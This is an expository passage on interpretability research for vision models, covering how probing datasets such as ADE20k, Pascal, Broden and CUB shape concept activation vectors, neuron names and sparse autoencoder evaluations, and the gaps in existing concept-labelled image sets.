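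A linear probe can score well on a concept even if no single unit looks like a detector for that concept to a person, because the probe uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in the representation. For example, it can detect teapots by combining hundreds of units that each respond a little to curved handles, glazed surfaces or kitchen scenes. A high score on a well-controlled test is good evidence that some weighted sum separates teapots from other things. To establish whether any single latent should be called "teapot", researchers need to test that latent separately, with people or labelled images.

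## How the choice of images changes the result

Probing the same model with different images can lead to different conclusions about it. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 collection. They explained the network once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both of which belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

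### One classifier, two explanations

They compared the two datasets using three methods. The simplest uses only the labels to explain a scene class. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's answer from the concepts people marked in each image, with a penalty that removes most concepts from the formula. The concepts with the largest weights make up the explanation.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
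|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The model's apparent association of corn fields with dogs and tires in the Pascal column probably comes from the choice of images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm pictures include people, while ADE20k's do not.

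The second method was Network Dissection, which names neurons by their overlap with outlined concepts. On both datasets, 123 neurons passed the usual cut-off of 0.04. According to the main text, 60 of them received very different names, but the appendix, which lists every neuron, shows 69. Neuron 257 was named "tent" on ADE20k and "bus" on Pascal, and neuron 384 was named "washer" on one and "bicycle" on the other. Some of the 69 changes were smaller, such as two neurons that went from "car" to "bus".

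A neuron that responds to two things could correctly receive two names. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this, and only seven of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both of their names. The check may miss some cases because the datasets use different vocabularies. ADE20k has the label "autobus", and all nine neurons named "bus" on Pascal score 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k. A neuron that responded to every bus in ADE20k would apparently also score 0.0.

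For the third comparison, they fitted CAVs to the network's last layer before the output, using 32 concepts that were fairly common in both datasets. They scored each CAV by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. The CAVs worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. However, the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087 across the 32 concepts, according to the paper's table and the values in its appendix. The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, probably because that is the median. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.267, which is still an angle of about 75 degrees.

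This layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The CAVs were therefore a little more alike than random directions would be.

### How accurate classifiers can point in different directions

Suppose a representation had only two numbers. The first, x, increases with curved handles, and the second, y, with glazed surfaces. A teapot adds 1 to each, on average, in any photograph. One collection shows dining rooms, where plates and tiles make y vary widely whether or not there is a teapot, so y has a standard deviation of 3 and x only 0.3. The other shows sheds, where the handles of baskets and watering cans make x vary widely instead, so the standard deviations are reversed.

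If x and y vary independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier gives each number the weight

weight = (average shift when the concept is present) / (variance of the number)

In the dining rooms this gives weights of 1/0.09 = 11.1 for x and 1/9 = 0.11 for y, and in the sheds the weights are swapped. The cosine between the two directions is 0.02, an angle of 89 degrees. With equal numbers of images with and without teapots, each classifier correctly labels 95% of the images in its own collection and 57% of those in the other. The teapots change the representation in the same way in both collections, and only the clutter around them differs.

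Perpendicular directions can also be harmless. If x and y rose and fell together in nearly every image, a classifier that used only x and one that used only y would give almost the same answers, even though their directions were perpendicular. Testing each CAV on the other dataset would distinguish this case from one where the classifiers disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues report how well each CAV works on its own dataset but not on the other, so we can't tell how often the two would disagree about an image. They also don't report the cosine between CAVs fitted on two halves of the same dataset, which would show how much of the difference is sampling noise. For TCAV, though, a change of direction matters even if the classifications agree, because TCAV computes its score from the direction itself.

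In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend finding the direction by subtracting the average representation of images without the concept from the average of images with it. In the teapot example, this gives (1, 1) for both collections. To test the method on concepts whose true direction they could measure, they stamped dates on photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG-16 networks they tested, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were. The classifier was better at separating the images, which it had been fitted to do.

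Subtracting averages reduces the influence of clutter unrelated to the concept, but not of a confound such as the laid table under every teapot. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to measure how much such confounds contribute to an ordinary CAV. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden, and fitted a probe for each object on 50 images with it and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. They fitted a second probe to recognise these false positives, without using any labelled examples of the object.

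The second probes still detected the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object. But part of the similarity follows from the procedure, because the first probe was used to select the examples for the second. The false alarms may also include things that look like the object, which would be a different problem from things that accompany it. The accuracy figures are still a reason for caution about small probing sets. With so few images and so many numbers per image, all 148 ordinary probes separated their fitting images perfectly.

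The direction may also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tests this with "spatially dependent" concept activation vectors (CAVs).

### Base rates and the number of images

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differed because of differences between the two collections, including how often each concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (roughly 100). This could easily affect the explanations built from labels, because a concept that appears in one image in 200 can do little to improve the overall fit, so the penalty tends to remove it.

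The effect on a CAV is less direct. Let π be the base rate and h the representation. The log-odds that an image contains the concept are

log [P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h)] = log [P(h | concept) / P(h | no concept)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The base rate appears only in the last term, which is the same for every image. If the two datasets differed only in their share of dog pictures, a linear probe that fits the data well and has enough examples would learn the same direction from both, and only its constant b would change. In practice, a low base rate often means few pictures of dogs, which makes the direction noisy.

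The 2022 results suggest that base rates were not the main cause of the low cosines. "Dog" is not among the 32 concepts, but "chair" is. Its base rates are similar in the two datasets, at 16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal, yet its cosine is only 0.034. The chairs' appearance and surroundings probably matter more than how many there are.

For naming neurons, rare concepts cause a further problem, because their scores are less precise. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a margin of error for several scores. For AUC it is

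margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2π(1 − π)n) )

where n is the number of images and δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the margin. With δ = 0.05, the margin for "dog" would be about 4 percentage points on Pascal and 14 on ADE20k, even though ADE20k has almost twice as many images. These are worst-case figures, but they grow when a neuron has many candidate names, since each one is another opportunity for a lucky match. To cover 1,000 candidates, the formula replaces δ with δ/1,000, and the margins for "dog" become 7 and 23 points.

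In simulations by Yan and colleagues, AUC and recall were much less stable than precision and IoU when a concept appeared in one image in 1,000. Accuracy was the most stable, but it is a poor score for rare concepts because always answering "no" would be 99.9% accurate.

Using more random images makes a concept activation vector (CAV) more repeatable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) keep the images of a concept fixed and vary the random images that serve as negatives. The variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so quadrupling N halves the typical error. They confirm this on a ResNet-50 with striped, zigzagged and dotted patterns. As N grows, the CAV approaches a limit that depends on where the random images come from, so very large samples from ADE20k and Pascal can give different directions even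 if each direction is repeatable.

The same limitation applies to other tests of stability. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) multiply a CAV's average F1 score by the average cosine between repeated fits on the same concept data. Yan and colleagues draw 100 resamples from one probing dataset, name each neuron again on every resample and keep the most frequent names until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. Resampling can show whether a name depends on a few particular images, but not whether it would change with a different collection, because every resample contains only images and labels from the original one. For example, a neuron could be named "tent" in all 100 resamples of ADE20k but "bus" on Pascal.

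### Automatic descriptions depend on the dataset too

Researchers can name a feature by choosing from a fixed list of labels, or they can show images to a multimodal language model and have it describe what the feature responds to. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, studied which settings produce good descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1 some images that activate a sparse autoencoder latent and some that do not, and had it write a short description. They scored the description by having GPT-4.1 judge which held-out images the description fits, then comparing these judgements with the latent's actual activity. They call these measures Semantic Label Quality (SLQ). The version below is an F1 score on balanced sets, where guessing scores 50%.

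| Setting | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 24 samples | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Images arranged in two grids | 59.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Images shown separately | 56.1% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Activation cut-off at the 40th percentile | 61.2% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Activation cut-off at the 80th percentile | 65.0% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
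| Random negatives | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated negatives | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

More samples helped on every dataset, but the best choice for each of the other settings varied between datasets. For faces, images that activated the latent strongly worked best. On the tissue slides, the strongest activations were often misleading. One latent seemed to respond to pale staining, and its top images included empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue.

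Generated negatives, which are images edited to remove the concept, helped with faces because it is easy to picture the same face without glasses. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. The advantage for faces also depended on which language model wrote the descriptions. With the open model Qwen3-VL, random negatives did better, at 66.9% against 64.7% for generated ones.

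For known facial attributes, Meissen and colleagues could compare the generated descriptions with the true labels. The descriptions scored 85.2% and the true labels 88.2%, which suggests that the measure works on faces. For tissue, a low score could also mean that GPT-4.1 is bad at recognising what the description refers to. Because the held-out images come from the same collection, a high score does not show that the description would hold for images from other collections.

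The study used DINOv3 for the faces and satellite images, so it shows that dataset choice still matters with a current encoder. The latents changed along with the images, and the tissue slides also had a different encoder, so the study does not repeat the 2022 experiment. The experiments on CAVs and neuron names by Lysnæs-Larsen, Wenkmann, Yan and their colleagues used older convolutional networks. None of these studies fits CAVs for the same concepts on two labelled datasets while keeping CLIP or a DINO model fixed. The geometry above applies to those models too, but the average cosine of 0.087 comes from one ResNet-18 and one pair of datasets.

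### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

The choice of dataset also determines which concepts an explanation can use. Someone who explains that a model recognises a bathroom by its toilet, shower and bathtub assumes that the model can recognise those objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting linear probes for the Broden concepts on features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They compared how well the probes recognised the concepts with how well the scene classifier recognised its own classes, using average precision normalised to a base rate of 1 in 365.

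The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In a second comparison, on a dataset of 200 bird species, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. "Water park" was nearly the opposite, since "roller coaster" scored 73.0% and the scene only 38.3%.

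The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scene scores come from a network trained on those scenes, while the concept scores come from probes on a network trained for something else (though features from a Places365 network gave similar results). Many of the concepts are also small objects, which are easy to lose in a single vector for the whole image. The 7.6% is low, but a random ranking would get only 0.3%.

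Still, the test exposes a weakness in some explanations. If a probe can barely detect screen doors, we have little reason to believe that the model uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, a condition they describe as necessary but not sufficient. Models without classes, such as DINO, don't allow this comparison, but it makes sense to report how learnable each concept is before interpreting its direction.

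### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection can draw on all 1,197 concepts in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts are useful to a person. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, respectively, and ticked those they could see. The page summed the weights of the ticked concepts into a score for each of four scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

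| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts in the picture. Their guesses about the model did not get better or worse, and were barely more accurate than guesses based on example photographs. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

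Participants then saw how the accuracy of an explanation increases with its length and chose the length they preferred from five options. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest a limit of 32 concepts. This limit is rough, because recognition was already worse at 16 than at 8 and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. It applies to the explanation that a person reads, so the probing dataset can still contain hundreds of concepts, and usually should.

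### When to match the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probing images that resemble the model's training images. They propose measuring the resemblance by removing the model's final layer and fitting a new one to reproduce the original model's predictions on the probing images. For a scene classifier, the new layer's predictions matched the original's 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The original layer would have matched perfectly in both cases, but the probing images did not contain enough information to recover it. For a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset, the predictions matched 89.3% of the time.

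The advice is sound if the aim is to explain what a model ordinarily does. To find out why a scene classifier labels certain photographs as bedrooms, researchers should use photographs like the ones it normally receives. Pascal's close-ups of dogs on beds would be misleading. But if the model is used on different images from those it was trained on, images from actual use are better. For example, a hospital should use its own scans to study how a classifier behaves on them.

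Matching test images to the training data is the wrong choice if the aim is to find out whether a feature generalises. Matched images probably share the training data's coincidences, such as teapots usually standing on tables, and may include few exceptions. A test of whether the feature works on drawings needs drawings, even if the training data contained few of them.

A single study can serve both aims by scoring the same teapot direction separately on ordinary photographs and on unusual images. If the second score is much lower, the first is still valid, but the direction describes the model's response to ordinary photographs and should not be called a general teapot feature.

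It is also hard to match a probing set to the training data of current encoders. Outsiders cannot sample CLIP's training images, for example. Those images presumably include drawings, paintings and product pictures as well as snapshots, so a probing set of only indoor photographs would not match them.

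## Which concept-labelled image sets exist and what they lack

Schwalbe concluded in a 2022 survey of concept analysis that many helpful image sets are available but that the field needs more of them. Both can be true, because the shortage could be of images, labels, images with several labels each, pictures in different styles, or a benchmark that everyone uses.

The survey's table covers 18 image sets used for concept analysis. The largest is an early version of the full ImageNet collection, with over three million pictures in 5,247 categories, and the smallest is FASSEG, with 270 portraits in which people outlined the eyes, nose and mouth. Fourteen consist mainly of photographs, one of X-rays and three of computer-generated shapes. None has labels for a picture's style or the place it comes from.

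### What each kind of label can test

The simplest sets, such as ImageNet and the Describable Textures Dataset, give each image one label. The Describable Textures Dataset sorts photographs under 47 words for textures. THINGS, which psychologists built to study how people recognise objects, has more than 26,000 photographs covering 1,854 object concepts. Researchers can use labels like these to test whether a direction separates pictures of teapots from pictures of other things.

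Image sets with one label per image don't record what else is in the picture. Suppose a test set has 10 photographs labelled "teapot" and another 10 that show a teapot but are labelled "dining table". A latent that is active on all 20 and no others has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5 for "teapot", so its F1 score is 0.67 even though all 20 photographs show a teapot.

A hierarchy of categories can add broader labels to images that have only one. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, so a picture of a grey whale also counts as a picture of a whale. Olson and colleagues used this to look for sparse autoencoder latents that represent broader concepts. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every class that activated it, then calculated the share of that category's classes that activated it. At layer 36 of a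 DINOv2 model, 90 latents that responded to several classes responded to every class in their category. These categories included whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The method needs no new labelling, but it only adds broader nouns, so it can't test for attributes such as wetness or colour.

Other sets list many attributes for each image. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. CelebA has 202,599 portraits of celebrities with 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "moustache". With several labels per image, a researcher can check whether a probe for one attribute relies on another, for example by comparing birds that have both a red wing and a curved beak with birds that have only one of the two.

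This works well only if the attributes describe the individual picture. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that AwA2, another popular set, has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes for each kind. All images of the same kind share the same labels, so the set has only 50 different lists of labels, and adding more pictures of zebras would not help to separate "striped" from the other attributes of zebras.

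Pixel-level labels also mark where a concept appears in an image, so a researcher can test whether a feature responds to a teapot or to the tablecloth beneath it. Methods that name neurons by how well their activations overlap with labelled regions depend on these labels. COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, outlines 80 kinds of object and marks over 1.7 million points on people's bodies. Schwalbe describes a way to turn these points into approximate outlines of nine body parts, including ears, wrists and ankles, so existing labels can sometimes be used to label new concepts.

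Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection, combines several formats. Bau and colleagues assembled it from ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and Describable Textures, and added colour labels automatically by assigning every pixel one of 11 common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
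| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

These add up to 1,376, more than the 1,197 concepts in Broden, probably because some words belong to more than one category. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

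However, most images in Broden don't have every kind of label. A photograph from Describable Textures has a texture label but no object labels, so a missing "teapot" label doesn't mean the photograph has no teapot. Bau and colleagues therefore scored each concept only on images that have at least one label of the same category. Anyone who fits a probe on Broden should choose negative examples in the same way.

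Broden also has few labels for simple patterns, although its images contain them. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Broden's labels described the image regions that most strongly activated units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among units that people could interpret, the labels were acceptable for 71% in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where descriptions written by people were acceptable for 82%.

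### How reliable CUB's labels are

CUB has many attribute labels per image, which suits it to probing, but the labels are noisy. Each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some attributes are hard to tell apart. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a belly that one worker calls red and another calls rufous, a reddish brown.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" introduced models that first predict labelled concepts and then use only those concepts to predict the class. To reduce noise in CUB's attribute labels, it took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of a crow species, every photograph of that species was labelled as having black wings. It then dropped attributes present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Many later studies use this version.

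*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the original labels for each image. The two sets of labels agreed on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to just 84% among the roughly 55% of pairs whose labels workers were most certain about, so low confidence explains little of the disagreement.

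Some attributes are typical of a species but hidden in a particular photograph, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of view. The vote sometimes erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing the body and tail of a bird in a picture that shows only its head.

The 82% is raw agreement, which can look high just because many attributes are rare, as can a probe's accuracy. CUB has only one worker's opinion per image, so it can't be used to calculate how often two people would agree.

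The species labels are particularly awkward for probing. A probe that matched the worker's labels on every photograph would score about 82% against the species labels. To score much higher, it would have to predict attributes that are typical of the bird but not visible, most easily by recognising the species. A probe that identified every species could get all 112 attributes right without detecting any of them.

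Saralajew and colleagues found signs that concept models do something like this. They trained a classifier to identify the species in each image from the workers' labels. It was right 37.5% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing but well below the 70% or more that concept models commonly achieve. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit on accuracy, because a model can also pick up fine differences that yes-or-no labels miss.

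They then made a model calculate each concept score from a small patch of the image. The accuracy with which they could predict species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. When they trained such a model on species labels, its scores for body, wing and tail attributes often depended on the bird's head instead of those parts.

Researchers probing for visible attributes should therefore use CUB's original labels and leave out attributes the worker could not see. They would still need a second person to label a sample to find out how much of a probe's error comes from errors in the labels.

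### How researchers test sparse autoencoders now

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled sets to check that making dictionaries more consistent does not make individual latents less informative. The paper mainly addresses the problem that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different dictionaries. Its method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a search for the best few latents for each input, and it produced more consistent dictionaries.

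The tasks for the vision models came from six classification sets: ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), SUN397 (397 scenes), Food-101 (101 foods), Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), Describable Textures (47 textures) and RAF-DB (7 facial emotions). Each category became a yes-or-no task, with images from the other categories in its set as negatives, for a total of 1,808 tasks.

They used 50 training images per category to choose the latents. After dividing each latent's activation by its average when active, they ranked latents by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative images. In the test with one latent, its absolute activation served as the score. In the test with five, they fitted a logistic regression. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve and averaged it over the six sets. These are the results for dictionaries 16 times as large as the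 representation:

| Method | CLIP, 1 latent | CLIP, 5 latents | DINOv2, 1 latent | DINOv2, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Three other methods scored between 0.42 and 0.46 with one latent and between 0.46 and 0.53 with five. A random ranking scores about 0.03, so a single latent often carries a lot of information about a category. Choi and colleagues conclude that ConSDL performs close to the best alternatives. That is fair for three of the four columns, but ConSDL came sixth of seven with five latents on DINOv2.

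The scoring rule may explain why iSAE scores low with one latent. An iSAE latent can be negative or positive, so it can represent two opposite things, and the rule mixes them up by taking the absolute value. The logistic regression keeps the sign, and iSAE does far better in that test.

The average also gives the seven emotions in RAF-DB as much weight as the thousand objects in ImageNet. The sets' base rates differ, so a random ranking would score about 0.14 on RAF-DB and 0.001 on ImageNet. Reporting each set separately, or normalising the scores to one base rate, makes such results easier to interpret.

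The suite covers objects, scenes, foods, textures and faces, but each image counts as positive for only one category in its set. The tests therefore can't show whether a latent for teapots still detects a teapot when the picture also contains a kettle, or whether it is responding to the table under the teapot instead. They also can't show whether two concepts in the same image activate separate latents.

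This matters for Choi and colleagues' claim that ConSDL finds finer concepts than other methods. In a small dictionary for CLIP, one latent responds to golden retrievers, while in a larger one, six related latents respond to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. A basic sparse autoencoder has one latent for beer bottles, but ConSDL has several, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

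ImageNet has a label for golden retrievers but none for muzzles, so the six sets can't test these interpretations. The evidence for them comes from example images and comparisons between latents. On CLIP, about 9,000 ConSDL latents reappeared in other training runs, compared with about 4,000 for the basic method. This shows that different runs produce similar latents, but it doesn't show that the latents match anything people would name. To test the finer concepts, researchers would need pictures of dogs with separate labels for fur, tails and muzzles.

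### Testing the same categories on unfamiliar images

Choi and colleagues tested individual latents on sets of mostly ordinary photographs, whereas Olson and colleagues tested a whole dictionary of latents at once on several kinds of image. Besides the sketches on which DINOv2 and CLIP lost accuracy, Olson and colleagues used three other sets with ImageNet categories. They fitted each linear classifier with and without a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

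| Representation | ImageNet | New photographs (V2) | Sketches | Difficult photographs (A) | Artistic renditions (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

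Sparse autoencoders raised accuracy in only 5 of the 12 comparisons on the four unfamiliar image sets. Olson and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as evidence that sparse autoencoders improve performance on unfamiliar images, though they note that ResNet is an exception. The largest change was a fall of 8.8 percentage points for DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The sparse autoencoders learned their dictionaries from ImageNet's training images, so the dictionaries may lack information that matters for artworks.

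The sets share category names, which made the comparison possible, but they give each image only one label. The classifiers could use thousands of latents, so the results don't show whether the latent that best detects photographed teapots also responds to drawn ones.

### The lack of a shared benchmark

Shared benchmarks for comparing representations exist. In *Concept generalization in visual representation learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2021) argued that people usually choose the unfamiliar concepts for such tests arbitrarily. They ranked the roughly 21,000 categories of the larger ImageNet collection by how far their meanings are from those of the standard 1,000, and made five groups of 1,000 from the ranking, each more distant than the last. They compared 31 models by fitting linear classifiers on each group.

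This works well for models trained only on the standard 1,000 categories. The results are harder to interpret for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because those images may include many from even the most distant group. The benchmark measures how well a model classifies categories, not whether particular features represent them.

Researchers still choose their own test sets and scores for claims about features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for standardised evaluation and list benchmarking among the open problems. A standard set would make results easier to compare, but if it gave each image only one label, it would have the same gaps as the current suite.

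### Which combinations are missing

The table below summarises the main sets. "Public" means that researchers can obtain the images. Permission to republish them in a new collection depends on each source's licence.

| Set | Label type | Concepts | Styles | Geographic labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | pixels; whole image for scenes and textures | 1,197 | photographs | none | public |
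| CUB | attributes per image; locations of body parts | 312 | photographs | none | public |
| COCO | outlines; points on people | 80 objects | photographs | none | public |
| Describable Textures | one per image | 47 | photographs | none | public |
| THINGS | one per image | 1,854 | photographs | none | public |
| ImageNet, standard version | one per image | 1,000 | mostly photographs | none | public |
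| SUN397, Food-101, Caltech-256 | one per image | 397, 101, 256 | mostly photographs | none | public |
| RAF-DB | one per image | 7 | photographs | none | public |
| dSprites | settings used to draw each image | 5 properties | computer-drawn shapes | none | public |

As of October 2026, neither these sets nor any others in Schwalbe's table cross concept, style and culture with human labels. The table covers only sets that researchers had used for concept analysis by 2022, so a suitable public collection may exist elsewhere. Some sets combine two of the three. For example, ImageNet-R shows familiar objects in several styles, and regional collections show the same kinds of object in different countries.

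A fully crossed set is easy to make when a computer draws the pictures. dSprites contains every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, or 737,280 images. Every shape appears in the same sizes, so a researcher can test whether a feature for "heart" depends on size without confusing size with shape. A set of real pictures covering 50 concepts in 4 styles and 5 regions, with 30 images of each combination, would require 30,000 images, and some combinations may hardly exist.

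Combining existing sets is not an adequate substitute, because if the drawings come from one collection and the regional photographs from another, style and region will both vary with the source. Even ADE20k and Pascal, which both consist of photographs, led to different explanations of the same model.

### Whether models can supply the labels

Multimodal language models can label images automatically, which may make the scarcity of labels matter less. They could add "table" and "cup" to ImageNet's teapot pictures, or search a large web collection for teapots in woodblock prints. This would help most with the shortage of images that have several labels, but it would not supply combinations missing from the collection. Sets such as synCUB and SUB are meant to fill such gaps with images generated to match chosen labels.

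*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) uses automatic labels on a large scale. For each latent of a sparse autoencoder, GPT-4.1 proposed a concept name and then marked up to about 1,000 images as showing the concept or not. It labelled the images in grids of 25, which is much cheaper than labelling them one at a time but slightly less accurate. Unchecked images stayed "not annotated" instead of counting as negatives, which avoids Broden's problem with missing labels.

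De Santis and colleagues wanted labels for training a classifier, and these would be less suitable for testing the latent. About half of the images activated the latent, so the selection favours one model. They also gave GPT-4.1 the 25 images that activated the latent most strongly as a reference, so its labels may follow what the latent responds to, even where that differs from the concept's name. An independent test of a latent needs images chosen without using it and labels from a model given only the concept's name and definition.

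De Santis and colleagues point out that class information still leaks into the labels when the labelling model's annotations depend on the image's class, as they did in an earlier method that used an object detector. CUB's species labels have much the same flaw.

When a concept is rare, most of a model's positive labels can be wrong even if the model is accurate overall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a teapot, and a model labels 95% of the teapots and 95% of the other pictures correctly. It will find 95 teapots but also wrongly label 495 other pictures as teapots, so 84% of its positive labels will be wrong. People can correct these errors with fairly little work, because they need to check only the 590 flagged pictures. Finding the five missed teapots among the other 9,410 takes much more work.

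Those misses may not be random. If the labelling model and the model under test learned from similar images, they may both fail to recognise an unusual teapot. The picture would then count as a correct negative, and the test would overstate how well the feature generalises.

Automatic labels therefore need checking against human labels for a random sample of images, including images the model did not flag. Existing human labels are not always good enough for this. If a model disagreed with CUB's species labels on 18% of pairs, it could be making mistakes, or it could be as accurate as the original workers. At least two people should label each image, and someone who knows the subject should settle their disagreements. The sample must also be large enough to measure errors separately for each style and region, because a model that is 95% accurate overall could still miss most of the teapots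 in woodblock prints.

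## Testing whether a feature holds across visual styles

A sparse autoencoder latent that matches the label "teapot" on photographs may not activate on a teapot in a woodblock print. Adding prints to the test set is not enough to check this, because if the prints also show different objects or come from a different archive, those differences could also lower the score.

### What counts as style

Content is what a picture depicts, and style is how it depicts it. One can tell them apart by asking whether an artist could change one without changing the other. An artist who has painted a teapot in watercolour could draw the same teapot in ink or paint a dog in watercolour instead, so "teapot" is a content label and "watercolour" is a style label.

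Art historians group works into styles by their form, such as contour, colour and texture, but also by what they represent (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI See like Art Historians?*). Forests, for example, can be part of what makes a painting Romantic. These style labels are also hard to apply consistently. When six art historians named the style of 50 artworks, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels for technique, such as "ink drawing", are probably safer for testing features than the names of movements.

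Cubist paintings are difficult cases even for the narrower definition. Cubist painters broke objects into fragments and combined several viewpoints, so a cubist guitar differs from a photographed one in shape as well as surface. "Guitar" is still a fair label if people recognise it, but "sound hole" may not be, because the painter may have left it out. Annotators therefore have to check which parts each picture shows. If viewers can't find the guitar either, a feature that doesn't activate is weak evidence about the model.

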